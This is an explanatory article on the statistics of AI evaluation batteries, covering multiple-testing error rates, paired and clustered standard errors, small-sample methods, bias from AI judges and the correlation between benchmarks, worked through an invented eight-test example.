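# Statistical validity of AI evaluation batteries made of several correlated tests

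## What a test battery is and why several tests mislead more often than one

An evaluation battery is a small set of tests that evaluators choose before seeing any results and use together to support a claim about an AI system. Each test consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. A developer might run one battery to check whether a new language model can help with a cyberattack, and another to check whether it refuses harmful requests. One test is seldom enough, because helping with a cyberattack, for example, can involve many skills and any one test samples only a few.

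Government bodies have begun to publish advice on how evaluators should put such a set together. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on the work of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to state their objective before running any tests, then to survey the public benchmarks (ready-made tests with their own items and scoring) and document what each one measures and how it relates to that objective. Interpreting the results is outside the document's scope. This is a large omission, because evaluators who run eight well-chosen tests still have to draw a conclusion from eight results.

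In an invented example, an evaluator runs eight tests, A to H, on a new model and its predecessor to find out whether the new model is more capable at dangerous tasks. For each test, the evaluator computes a p-value, which is small when chance alone would rarely produce a gain as large as the one observed. The p-values are one-sided, so only gains count as evidence.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
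|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| At or below 0.05? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Five of the eight tests have p-values below the customary 0.05. The evaluator could report that the new model is more capable at five kinds of dangerous task, that it is more capable at something, or that the evidence does not show a gain on every test. The table seems to support all three conclusions, but they have different risks of error, and the evaluator cannot work out those risks from the 0.05 threshold for individual tests alone.

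### Errors in a single test

The null hypothesis of a test is the claim the evaluator will reject if the evidence against it is strong enough. For each of A to H it is "the new model is no more capable than its predecessor at the tasks this test samples", which includes the case where the new model is worse. The textbook *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) calls a p-value valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is c or less is at most c, for any level c. So if the new model were no better at A's tasks, a valid p-value would be 0.004 or less in at most 4 of every 1,000 repetitions of the test, on average. The chance that the null hypothesis is true also depends on how plausible a gain was before the test, which the p-value does not take into account, so a p-value of 0.004 does not mean that this chance is 0.4%.

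The evaluator sets a significance level in advance, here 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which in the example means announcing a gain that does not exist. When the p-value is valid, the probability of a false positive is at most 5%. A false negative is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, so that a real gain goes unnoticed. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. A test with power 0.8 against a gain of ten percentage points misses such a gain one time in five. Test H's p-value of 0.70 may reflect either the absence of any gain or low power. As Hemerik puts it, an evaluator who does not reject the null hypothesis makes no claim at all.

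Scientists usually treat a false positive as worse than a false negative, partly, according to Hemerik, because rejections are what they publish. For dangerous capabilities, the false negative may well be worse, because it can lead a developer to release a more dangerous model without extra safeguards, while a false positive may cause only some delay and unneeded precautions. This is a good reason to care about power, and perhaps to choose a significance level above 0.05. Evaluators still need to know the battery's false-positive rate, because without it they cannot tell how strong the evidence from an alarm is.

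### The sum for eight tests

Suppose that the new model is exactly as capable as its predecessor on all eight tests. Suppose also, for the moment, that the tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the result of another. Each test then avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, all eight avoid one with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.663, and the probability of a false positive somewhere is

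$$1 - 0.95^8 = 0.337,$$

or 34%. An evaluator who concludes "more capable" as soon as any test rejects will be wrong about one such model in three, even though each test on its own errs only one time in twenty. For m independent tests at level α, Hemerik gives the general form 1 − (1 − α)^m. At 0.05 it passes one half with the fourteenth test.

Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem in trials that judge a drug by several outcomes, called endpoints. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the United States drug regulator, shows how the risk grows. If each endpoint has a 2.5% chance of a falsely favourable result, the chance of at least one such result is about 5% for two independent endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Correlation between endpoints may lower these chances, but they remain too high, and the same is true of the 34%.

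The expected number of false positives is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, whatever the correlation between the tests. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so each test contributes 0.05 however closely it is tied to the others. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt tuning, uses the same calculation to get 3 expected false positives from 60 independent tests. The result would be the same if those tests were correlated.

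Correlation does change how the false positives cluster. With eight independent tests and no real gain, the evaluator sees no false positives 66% of the time, exactly one 28% of the time, and two or more 6% of the time. If the eight tests were copies of one another, all eight would reject together 5% of the time and none would reject otherwise. The average number of false positives is 0.4 in both cases. The five rejections in the example, against an expected 0.4, are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because if A to E were near-copies, a single unlucky sample could have produced all five.

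### Families and error rates

A family is the set of tests over which the evaluator controls an error rate. In the example it is the eight tests, but the evaluator chooses what to include, and that choice determines how many tests the error rate covers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) declares two families for leaderboards, which rank many models on one benchmark, before any p-value is known. One family contains only the comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, which is 9 tests for ten models, and the other contains every possible pair, which is 45. The paper also warns about running 40 such comparisons at 0.05 each without correction. If they were independent and no pair of models truly differed, the formula above would give an 87% chance of at least one false positive.

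The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in the family. For the uncorrected battery, this rate is 34% when all eight null hypotheses are true. A procedure has weak control if it keeps the rate at or below 5% in that case, and strong control if it does so no matter which of the null hypotheses are true.

Weak control limits the family-wise error rate only when every null hypothesis is true, which is easy to overlook. An evaluator might start with one overall test, at level 0.05, of the hypothesis that the new model has improved on none of the eight, and test A to H individually, each at 0.05, only if the overall test rejects. When all eight null hypotheses are true, a false positive requires the overall test to reject first, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. But if the new model is much better at A and unchanged on the other seven,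 the overall test will almost always reject, correctly. The evaluator then tests the seven true null hypotheses without correction, and if those tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among them is 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%.

New models probably usually improve at some things and not at others. This is why the FDA asks for control "regardless of which and how many" endpoints have no effect, and why "family-wise control" without an adjective means strong control. Weak control is enough in only one case, when the evaluator will claim that the model has improved on at least one test but will not name the test. That claim is false only when all eight null hypotheses are true. An evaluator who names the tests that improved needs strong control.

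Even strong control at the 5% level guarantees only that, over many batteries, at least 95% will contain no false rejection. It does not guarantee that 95% of the batteries with rejections are free of false ones, though people tend to read it that way. If a developer tested many models and none had improved on any test, every rejection would be false, however strict the level.

In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a more lenient standard, the false discovery rate. It is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero when the evaluator rejects nothing. Suppose the gains on A to E are real and so large that those tests always reject, while F, G and H are independent tests of tasks on which nothing has changed. Testing everything at 0.05 then gives a family-wise error rate of 1 − 0.95³ = 14%, but a false discovery rate of only 2.5%, because one false rejection alongside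 five correct ones counts as 1/6 rather than 1.

The false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate when every null hypothesis is true and never exceeds it otherwise, as Cosma Shalizi explains in his online notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024). His example is brain imaging, where a researcher may run some sixteen thousand tests, one for each small block of the brain, and can tolerate one or two false positives. In a battery of eight dangerous-capability tests, each rejection may trigger its own decision, and correct rejections on other tests do not offset a false one. In a small family, adding a few tests on which the new model is certain to show a gain also lowers the false discovery rate without making any of the existing claims safer. The family-wise error rate is therefore usually the better standard for a battery of this size.

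The choice of correction can change which results an evaluator reports as significant. *ProactBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, tested 36 correlations between pairs of benchmark measures across 16 models. One of its own measures, Recovery, correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks before any correction. All three correlations remained significant after a correction that controls the false discovery rate, but none did after one that controls the family-wise error rate.

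### Assumptions behind the 34%

The calculation makes several assumptions that often fail for real batteries, most obviously that the tests are independent. Evaluators run all the tests on the same two models, and the tests may require overlapping skills or even share items, so a lucky result on one can make a lucky result on another more likely. The rest of the example therefore assumes that the tests are correlated. Each test has a test statistic, the number used to compute its p-value, and the eight statistics follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. This is the correlation under repeated sampling, meaning across hypothetical reruns of the whole battery on fresh items.

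The calculation also requires the total number of tests run. If the evaluator ran twelve but reported only eight, the correct figure for independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, but a reader who sees only the eight cannot calculate this. Even the evaluator may not know the true number, because they may forget some variants that somebody ran and dropped, or not think of them as tests.

Evaluators also make choices after results start to come in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that they may need to adjust prompts across successive runs or refine a scoring rubric in light of early outputs, and asks them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This is sensible advice for finding the upper limit of a model's ability. But with each revision, even an honest evaluator can settle on the version with the smaller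 p-value without noticing. This is a reason to preregister, which means making a dated record of the tests, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing results.

### How often benchmark papers use statistics at all

Much of the published work on AI benchmarks compares results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so it does not address these problems. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which presents the evalstats software package, writes that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers "report any statistics". The figure comes from a narrower finding by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, filtered them by keyword and automatic screening, and had 29 expert reviewers select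 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. Of these, 16.0%, or about 71 articles, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". An article that reported only average scores would be counted in the other 84%, even though an average is a statistic.

The 16% figure deserves some caution. Two reviewers read each of 46 sampled papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 over all the categorical questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The articles date from 2024 or earlier, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. This matters because developers run many dangerous-capability tests in-house. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cites the 16% and rightly warns that it does not show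 the untested differences to be spurious. Many of them may be large enough to pass any statistical test. Still, correcting for multiple tests requires running more than one, so the share of these articles that made the correction cannot be above 16% and is presumably a good deal lower.

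## Getting a valid p-value from each test

Every correction for multiple tests assumes that the individual tests' p-values are valid. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the eight tests A to H needs a p-value of at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% only if a test whose null hypothesis is true produces a p-value that low at most 0.625% of the time.

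Suppose the standard errors in all eight tests are half their correct size. The standard error measures how far a result would typically fall from its true value if the evaluator repeated the test, and the test statistic is the observed gain divided by it. Halving the standard error doubles the test statistic, so each test with a true null hypothesis has about a 10.6% chance of giving a p-value at or below the corrected threshold of 0.00625. If the eight tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 59%, compared with 34% for eight valid tests with no correction. A stricter threshold would help only if the evaluator knew how wrong the standard errors were, and in that case they could fix the standard errors instead.

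### What counts as random

If an evaluator ran test A a second time, the model might answer the same items differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The evaluator might also use different items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of chance and adapts standard formulas from other sciences to language-model tests. Most later work on the subject, including much of what follows, builds on that paper. Miller treats the items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items and writes the score on item i as

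$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where x_i is the model's average score on that item over many runs and ε_i is the luck of a single run. If the evaluator runs each of n items K times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n},$$

where Var(x) is the variance between items and σ_i² is the variance between runs of item i. More runs shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both.

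In one of Miller's examples, the model either passes or fails each item, and its probability of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ_i² is 1/6. With 300 items and ten runs of each, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the 300 items as fixed and only the runs as random, it is 0.7 points. Both are correct, but the smaller is the standard error of the model's accuracy on these 300 items, and the larger is that of its accuracy on the whole population of tasks they were drawn from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the United States standards agency NIST, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. An evaluator who treats the 3,000 answers as 3,000 separate items gets 0.9 points, which is wrong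 for both.

The null hypotheses of A to H concern the tasks that each test samples, so the evaluator has to treat the items as a random sample. This assumption is partly false, because people who write test items by hand do not draw them from an existing set. The p-value therefore applies at most to other items that the same process might have produced. It does not measure whether those items resemble real attacks.

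Some evaluators try to remove random variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this because it changes what the test measures. In one of Miller's calculations, a model that averages 67% at its normal temperature scores 75% at temperature zero.

### Two models on the same items

Since both models in the example attempt the same items, the evaluator can subtract the old model's score from the new model's on each item and analyse the differences d_i. The paired standard error of the average difference is

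$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

Suppose test A has 200 pass-or-fail items. The old model passes 80 and the new one passes 97, an improvement of 8.5 percentage points. Only the new model passes 30 of the items (gains), only the old model passes 13 (losses), and the two models have the same result on the other 157. The formula gives a standard error of 3.23 points, so the test statistic is 8.5/3.23 = 2.63 and the one-sided p-value is 0.004, as in the original table.

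An evaluator who ignored the pairing would combine the two models' separate standard errors and get a standard error of 5.0 points, with a p-value of 0.043. When both models tend to fail the same items, the unpaired calculation overstates the uncertainty, which reduces power but doesn't create extra false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3.

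The standard error also determines how large a gain the test can detect. For 80% power at a one-sided level of 0.05, the true gain has to be about 2.5 standard errors, or 8 points for test A. If test H had the same standard error, its p-value of 0.70 would mean that the new model scored 1.7 points lower than the old one, and a true gain of up to 3.6 points would still be compatible with that result at the 5% level. Detecting smaller effects requires many more items. Miller calculates that a difference of 3 points takes about 969 items to detect with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, under fairly favourable assumptions. Repeated runs also help when a model's answers to the same item vary. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, running each item ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

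### Items that come in groups

The paired formula assumes that the items are independent draws. Items often come in groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one text or several steps of one simulated attack. A model that misunderstands the text may then fail all its questions at once, so five items carry less information than five unrelated ones. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group c before squaring them:

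$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose that the 200 items of test A belonged to 40 attack scenarios of five items each. The 30 gains fall in ten scenarios, three in each. The 13 losses fall in five others, four with three losses and one with a single loss. A scenario with three gains contributes (3 − 5 × 0.085)² = 6.6 to the sum, whereas its five items would contribute only 2.5 if the evaluator treated them separately. The result for test A now depends heavily on the calculation:

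| Calculation for test A | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, separate items | 5.0 points | 0.043 |
| Paired, separate items | 3.2 points | 0.004 |
| Paired, 40 scenarios of five items | 5.5 points | 0.060 |

The observed gain is 8.5 points in every row. If the items were grouped into scenarios, only the p-value in the last row would be valid, and the evaluator would not reject the null hypothesis. In the rest of the example, the items are separate, so the p-value of 0.004 is valid.

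The ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one varies between real benchmarks. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found a ratio of 1.1 on RACE-H (a reading test), 1.9 on MGSM (the same maths problems in several languages) and 3.05 on DROP (another reading test). In August 2026, Mandujano Reyes simulated tests with 250 clusters under three combinations of cluster size and within-cluster correlation. The ratio averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1. Each average comes from only 30 simulated datasets, but the ranges are narrow, from 1.91 to 2.40 for the third combination.

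For a one-sided test at the nominal 5% level, ratios of 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 would imply false-positive rates of about 12%, 15% and 22%. However, Miller and Mandujano Reyes measured the ratio for the average score of a single model, and it may well be smaller in a comparison of two models. When the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's, any difficulty that a passage poses equally to both cancels, and only the effect of whatever makes the passage favour one model remains. The evaluator should therefore calculate the clustered error from the score differences instead of using a ratio from another study.

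Repeated runs of one item also form a cluster. The software package *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) handles them by resampling whole clusters when estimating uncertainty. This avoids counting 3,000 answers as 3,000 items, but like the formula above, it needs a reasonable number of clusters. Test A with scenarios would have 40.

### Tests with fewer than 100 items

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation can be poor with only a few dozen items. Arawjo ran simulations to find out which methods still work below 100 items and built the results into the evalstats package. The simulations covered pass-or-fail scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Some of the data were artificial, with pass rates from 2% to 98% and awkward distributions, such as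 one in which 70% of scores are zero. For the rest, Arawjo drew small samples from large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value.

One measure of success was coverage, the share of repetitions in which a confidence interval contains the true value. For a 95% interval, coverage should be 95%. The bootstrap, a popular way to calculate such intervals, was the most disappointing method. The evaluator draws a new sample of items from the observed ones, with replacement, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repeats, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. On pass-or-fail comparisons between two models, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage averaged 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100.

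Bootstrap intervals from small tests fail most clearly when successes are rare. A model with a true pass rate of 2% has a 74% chance of failing every item in a 15-item test (0.98¹⁵ = 0.74). Every bootstrap sample then consists of 15 failures, so the interval runs from zero to zero and misses the true pass rate. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 26%. The problem is smaller for numeric scores. For 15 items from a roughly normal distribution, the bootstrap interval is about 12% too narrow, because resampling slightly understates the spread of the scores and ignores the uncertainty in estimating that spread. This implies coverage of about 92%, and Arawjo found 91.7% for continuous scores.

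The bootstrap does better on real benchmarks than on artificial data. For pass-or-fail comparisons sampled from real results, its coverage was 83% with 15 items but reached 95% with 80. Poor coverage does not always mean many false positives. When the two models were equal, the ordinary bootstrap interval for pass-or-fail scores wrongly excluded zero only 2.3% of the time, because an interval from zero to zero is correct when there is no gain. For these scores, the main risk is misstating the size of a gain. Some variants are worse. In a demonstration with 20 real items, BCa, a version meant to correct the ordinary bootstrap, gave a false positive 12% of the time when comparing equally good prompts.

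The methods Arawjo recommends for comparing two models performed as follows on artificial data. The figures in brackets are for the worst single setting.

| Scores | Interval for the gain | Coverage | Test | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Bonett–Price | 97.9% (91.7%) | McNemar's test, mid-p version | 1.9% (7.7%) |
| Between 0 and 1 | Logit-t | 95.0% (86.7%) | Wilcoxon signed-rank | 4.8% (9.7%) |
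| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Normal-inverse-gamma | 95.2% (87.3%) | Wilcoxon signed-rank | 4.1% (8.7%) |

The worst settings overstate the problem because Arawjo ran each of them only 300 times. Among hundreds of settings, a few would show a false-positive rate of about 9% by chance alone, even if every test were exact.

The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss to the data so that its width is never zero. McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two models differ. Test A has 43 of these, and if the models were equally capable, each would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The exact p-value is therefore the probability of getting 30 or more heads in 43 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.007. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of exactly 30 heads and gives 0.005, close to the 0.004 from the paired formula. It has more power than the exact test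 but is not strictly guaranteed to be valid, although it was still conservative on average in the simulations.

For numeric scores, the Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. An alternative in Chandrahas's package, a sign-flip test, randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the average gain is at least as large as the observed one. The sign-flip test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the two models are interchangeable on every item. On pass-or-fail scores it amounts to the exact McNemar test, and the two tests had identical false-positive rates in Arawjo's simulations.

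### Scores from AI judges

All these methods assume the scores are correct. Evaluators often have another language model, called a judge, score open-ended answers. Judges' random errors add noise that the standard error already includes. Judges also have systematic biases, such as giving higher scores to longer or more confident answers. A bias that raises both models' scores equally cancels in the comparison. But if a judge scores long answers higher and the new model writes longer ones, the scores will include a spurious gain.

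Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge's bias favours the new one by an average of 2 points out of 100. With 400 items and a standard deviation of 20 points in the per-item score differences, the standard error is 1 point, and a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive 64% of the time. With 1,600 items the rate rises to 99%, because the standard error shrinks and the bias does not. If a noisier judge had the same bias but a standard deviation of 40 points, the rate with 400 items would be only 26%. The noisier judge agrees less with human raters but produces fewer false positives, because its larger standard error makes the bias harder to detect.

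Tests can be invalid even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when the agreement score was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with an agreement score of 0.81 still produced about 37% false positives.

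Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the bias with a small set of human scores. The evaluator picks a random subset L of the items for people to score, while the judge scores everything. Let f_i be the new model's gain on item i according to the judge and h_i its gain according to the human raters. In its basic form, the corrected estimate is

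$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} f_i + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} (h_i - f_i),$$

where U is the set of items without human scores. The first term is the judge's estimate, and the second is an estimate of the judge's error. The standard error has to include the uncertainty of both.

In the 400-item example, the judge might find an average gain of 2.0 points, which gives a p-value of 0.023 in a naive test. People then score both models' answers on 40 random items and find gains that are 1.8 points smaller than the judge's on average, so the corrected gain is 0.2 points. If the differences between the human and judge gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, the corrected gain has a standard error of 2.6 points and a p-value of 0.47. The standard error would be about 3.2 points with the human scores alone, so the judge's scores still add some information.

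A later version of the method gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. The evaluator has to estimate this weight from the same human scores, and with only 15 to 50 of them the estimate is unstable. Arawjo therefore stabilises the weight by resampling and adds its uncertainty to the standard error. The false-positive rates for two paired tests at the 5% level were:

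| Test | Simulated judges, uncorrected | Simulated judges, corrected | Real judges, uncorrected | Real judges, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 15.4% | 5.3% | 78.8% | 5.3% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 15.6% | 4.4% | 85.5% | 4.3% |

The uncorrected false-positive rates for real judges overstate the usual risk. In those comparisons, Arawjo deliberately had a different judge score each group, so any difference in strictness between the judges showed up as a false gain. An evaluator who uses one judge for both models would probably see far fewer false positives.

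A more realistic case uses 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had already scored the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then averaged the scores of six AI judges, whose agreement with the raters was 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial". A test on the raw judge scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but after correction with 30 human scores per topic, the p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random subsets of human scores, the test found a difference 5.0% of the time.

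The correction requires that the items for human scoring be chosen at random. If people score only the easy or suspicious answers, the guarantee no longer holds, although the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test stayed close to 5% on average in simulations of this mistake. For a comparison on shared items, people have to score both models' answers to each chosen item. The evaluator also has to tune the judge on other items, because a judge adjusted to fit the human scores will look more accurate than it is. The human scores also have to be good, which may be the hardest requirement to meet for a test of, say, advanced cyberattacks.

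Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per model. The effective number of human scores is approximately

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_L}{1 - \rho^2(1 - N_L/N)},$$

where N_L is the number of items with human scores, N is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores. With 30 human scores among 300 items and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 47, so the judge is worth about 17 extra human scores. Below ρ² = 0.2 there is little to gain. These thresholds come from the developer of the software, in simulations that the same developer designed, so independent checks would be useful. The evalstats implementation also cannot yet combine the correction with repeated runs.

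### Official guidance on uncertainty

Government advice on this is recent and fairly general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to Arawjo, the draft recommends quantifying uncertainty with confidence intervals, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What Information Should AI Evaluators Share?* (2026) calls for "error mitigation" when an AI judge does the scoring. Arawjo objects that neither document recommends methods for small tests or for AI judges. This is a serious gap, because an evaluator could follow the advice on intervals by using a bootstrap on 20 items and report a range that is much too narrow.

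*New Report*, NIST's announcement of a February 2026 publication by Keller and colleagues, warns that common analyses may confuse different notions of performance or misstate their uncertainty. Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty together with each language model's ability. They tested these on 22 language models and three benchmarks and, according to the NIST abstract, obtained correct estimates of generalized accuracy with less uncertainty than methods without a regression model. The gain in precision depends on choosing the right statistical model, and that choice can go wrong without any warning. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a related model to weakly clustered pass-or-fail data, the software sometimes estimated the variation between clusters as zero, which would have left the evaluator with the naive standard error.

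## Where correlation between tests comes from

The running example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tests. With a real battery, the evaluator has to estimate the correlation. The correlation between benchmarks across the models on a public leaderboard is usually the wrong one to use.

The error rates of A to H depend on sampling correlation, which is the correlation of the test statistics under repeated sampling, when the two models stay fixed and only the items and runs change. It differs from correlation across models, the tendency of models on a leaderboard that score well on one benchmark to score well on the others.

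### Scores that agree and errors that do not

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. To see how little such a number reveals about sampling errors, take two invented benchmarks with 500 separate items each. Across models, the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on both benchmarks and a correlation of 0.98. Each observed score S is the true score T plus a sampling error e of about 2 points. With equal variances on the two benchmarks, the correlation on the leaderboard is

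$$\mathrm{corr}(S_1,S_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T_1,T_2)+\mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}=\frac{0.98\times 225+0}{225+4}=0.96.$$

The benchmarks share neither items nor runs, so the covariance of their errors, and therefore the sampling correlation, is zero, or nearly zero if something minor, such as a server fault, affects both. Getting easy items on one benchmark has no effect on which items a model gets on the other. The leaderboard correlation contains almost no information about the sampling correlation, because nearly all the variation on a leaderboard comes from real differences between models. Even if the errors were perfectly correlated, the leaderboard correlation would rise only from 0.96 to 0.98.

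The same reasoning applies to tests of overlapping skills. If a shared skill improves, both tests will tend to correctly show the gain. But the shared skill does not make their false positives coincide when nothing has improved.

Confusing the two correlations can lead an evaluator to greatly underestimate the risk of a false positive. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks, across the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. An evaluator who used 0.79 as the sampling correlation of eight tests, each at the 0.05 level, would calculate a 14% chance of at least one false positive. If the tests have separate items and runs, the actual chance is 34%.

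### When correlation across models matters

Some evaluators have no predecessor to compare a model with, so they ask whether the model is unusual. They might raise an alarm if it scores above 95% of a set of reference models on any of eight tests. The null hypothesis is that the model is an ordinary member of the reference population. Repeating the procedure means drawing another model from that population, so the relevant correlation between tests is the one across models. If that correlation is 0.79 and the scores are roughly normally distributed, an ordinary model sets off the alarm 14% of the time.

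This null hypothesis is hard to defend for a new model because scores rise over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. So a model released next month is not a random draw from last year's models, and a high score may only reflect how new it is. Zhu also counts the same base model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations, so the 96 rows contain less information than 96 unrelated models would.

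Small reference sets also make correlations between tests harder to estimate precisely. In *ProactBench*, the correlations between six standard benchmarks across 16 models range from 0.64 to 0.97 and average 0.83. With 16 models, an approximate 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.57 to 0.94. The top 5% of 16 models is also less than one model, so the evaluator must assume the shape of the distribution to set the alarm threshold.

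### How much of a set of benchmarks is repetition

Correlation across models is also useful for judging how many different abilities a set of benchmarks covers. Sha and Zhao measure this with an effective dimension. They first break the differences between models into uncorrelated components, each a weighted combination of the scores. If component i accounts for a share λ_i of the total variance, the effective dimension is

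$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 when a single component accounts for everything and K when K components have equal shares. For the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, it is 1.7. Removing MMLU-Pro changes it by less than 0.02, because BBH already ranks the models in almost the same order. Removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark does.

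Correlations between tests depend heavily on which models are in the data. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning) have a correlation of about 0.5. In a selected group of 188 well-known models, the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) found that the same leaderboard has an effective dimension of 1.8 for all models but 3.9 for the top 10%. In a mixed population, large differences in general ability hide the finer differences among the best models.

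Wang also analysed a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, using data on 49 frontier models from Epoch AI, a research institute. The effective dimension was 7.1, or 5.7 for the better-performing half of the models. With only 49 models, even 31 unrelated benchmarks would have an effective dimension of about 31 × 49/(31 + 49) = 19, according to a formula that Sha and Zhao give for random data, so 7.1 should be compared with 19 rather than 31. For half as many models the formula gives about 14, so the drop from 7.1 to 5.7 may be due only to the smaller number of models.

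Benchmarks for physical AI, which covers robots and spatial reasoning, show less repetition. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, collected the scores of 51 models on 12 such benchmarks and ran 159 of the missing evaluations. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.49. Two pairs were close substitutes, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86, and both benchmarks in the second pair test pointing at a location in an image. Merging each pair into one column moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the average ranking. Removing the effect of general ability, which they measured with nine other benchmarks, cut the average correlation by about half.

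| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Correlation across models | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 0.96 (closest pair) | 1.7 |
| Wang, Epoch AI data | 49 | 31 | not used here | 7.1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 (average) | at most 1.6 |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 12 | 0.49 (average) | at most 3.1 |

The last two dimensions are calculated from the first component's share of the variance, which is 79.4% in Zhu's data and 55.2% in Navasardyan and Davtyan's. A low correlation in such data can mean that two benchmarks measure different abilities or that one of them is noisy.

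None of these dimensions is a valid number of tests to divide a significance level by. For eight test statistics with a sampling correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 2.9. But if each test is run at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 22%, about the same as for five independent tests.

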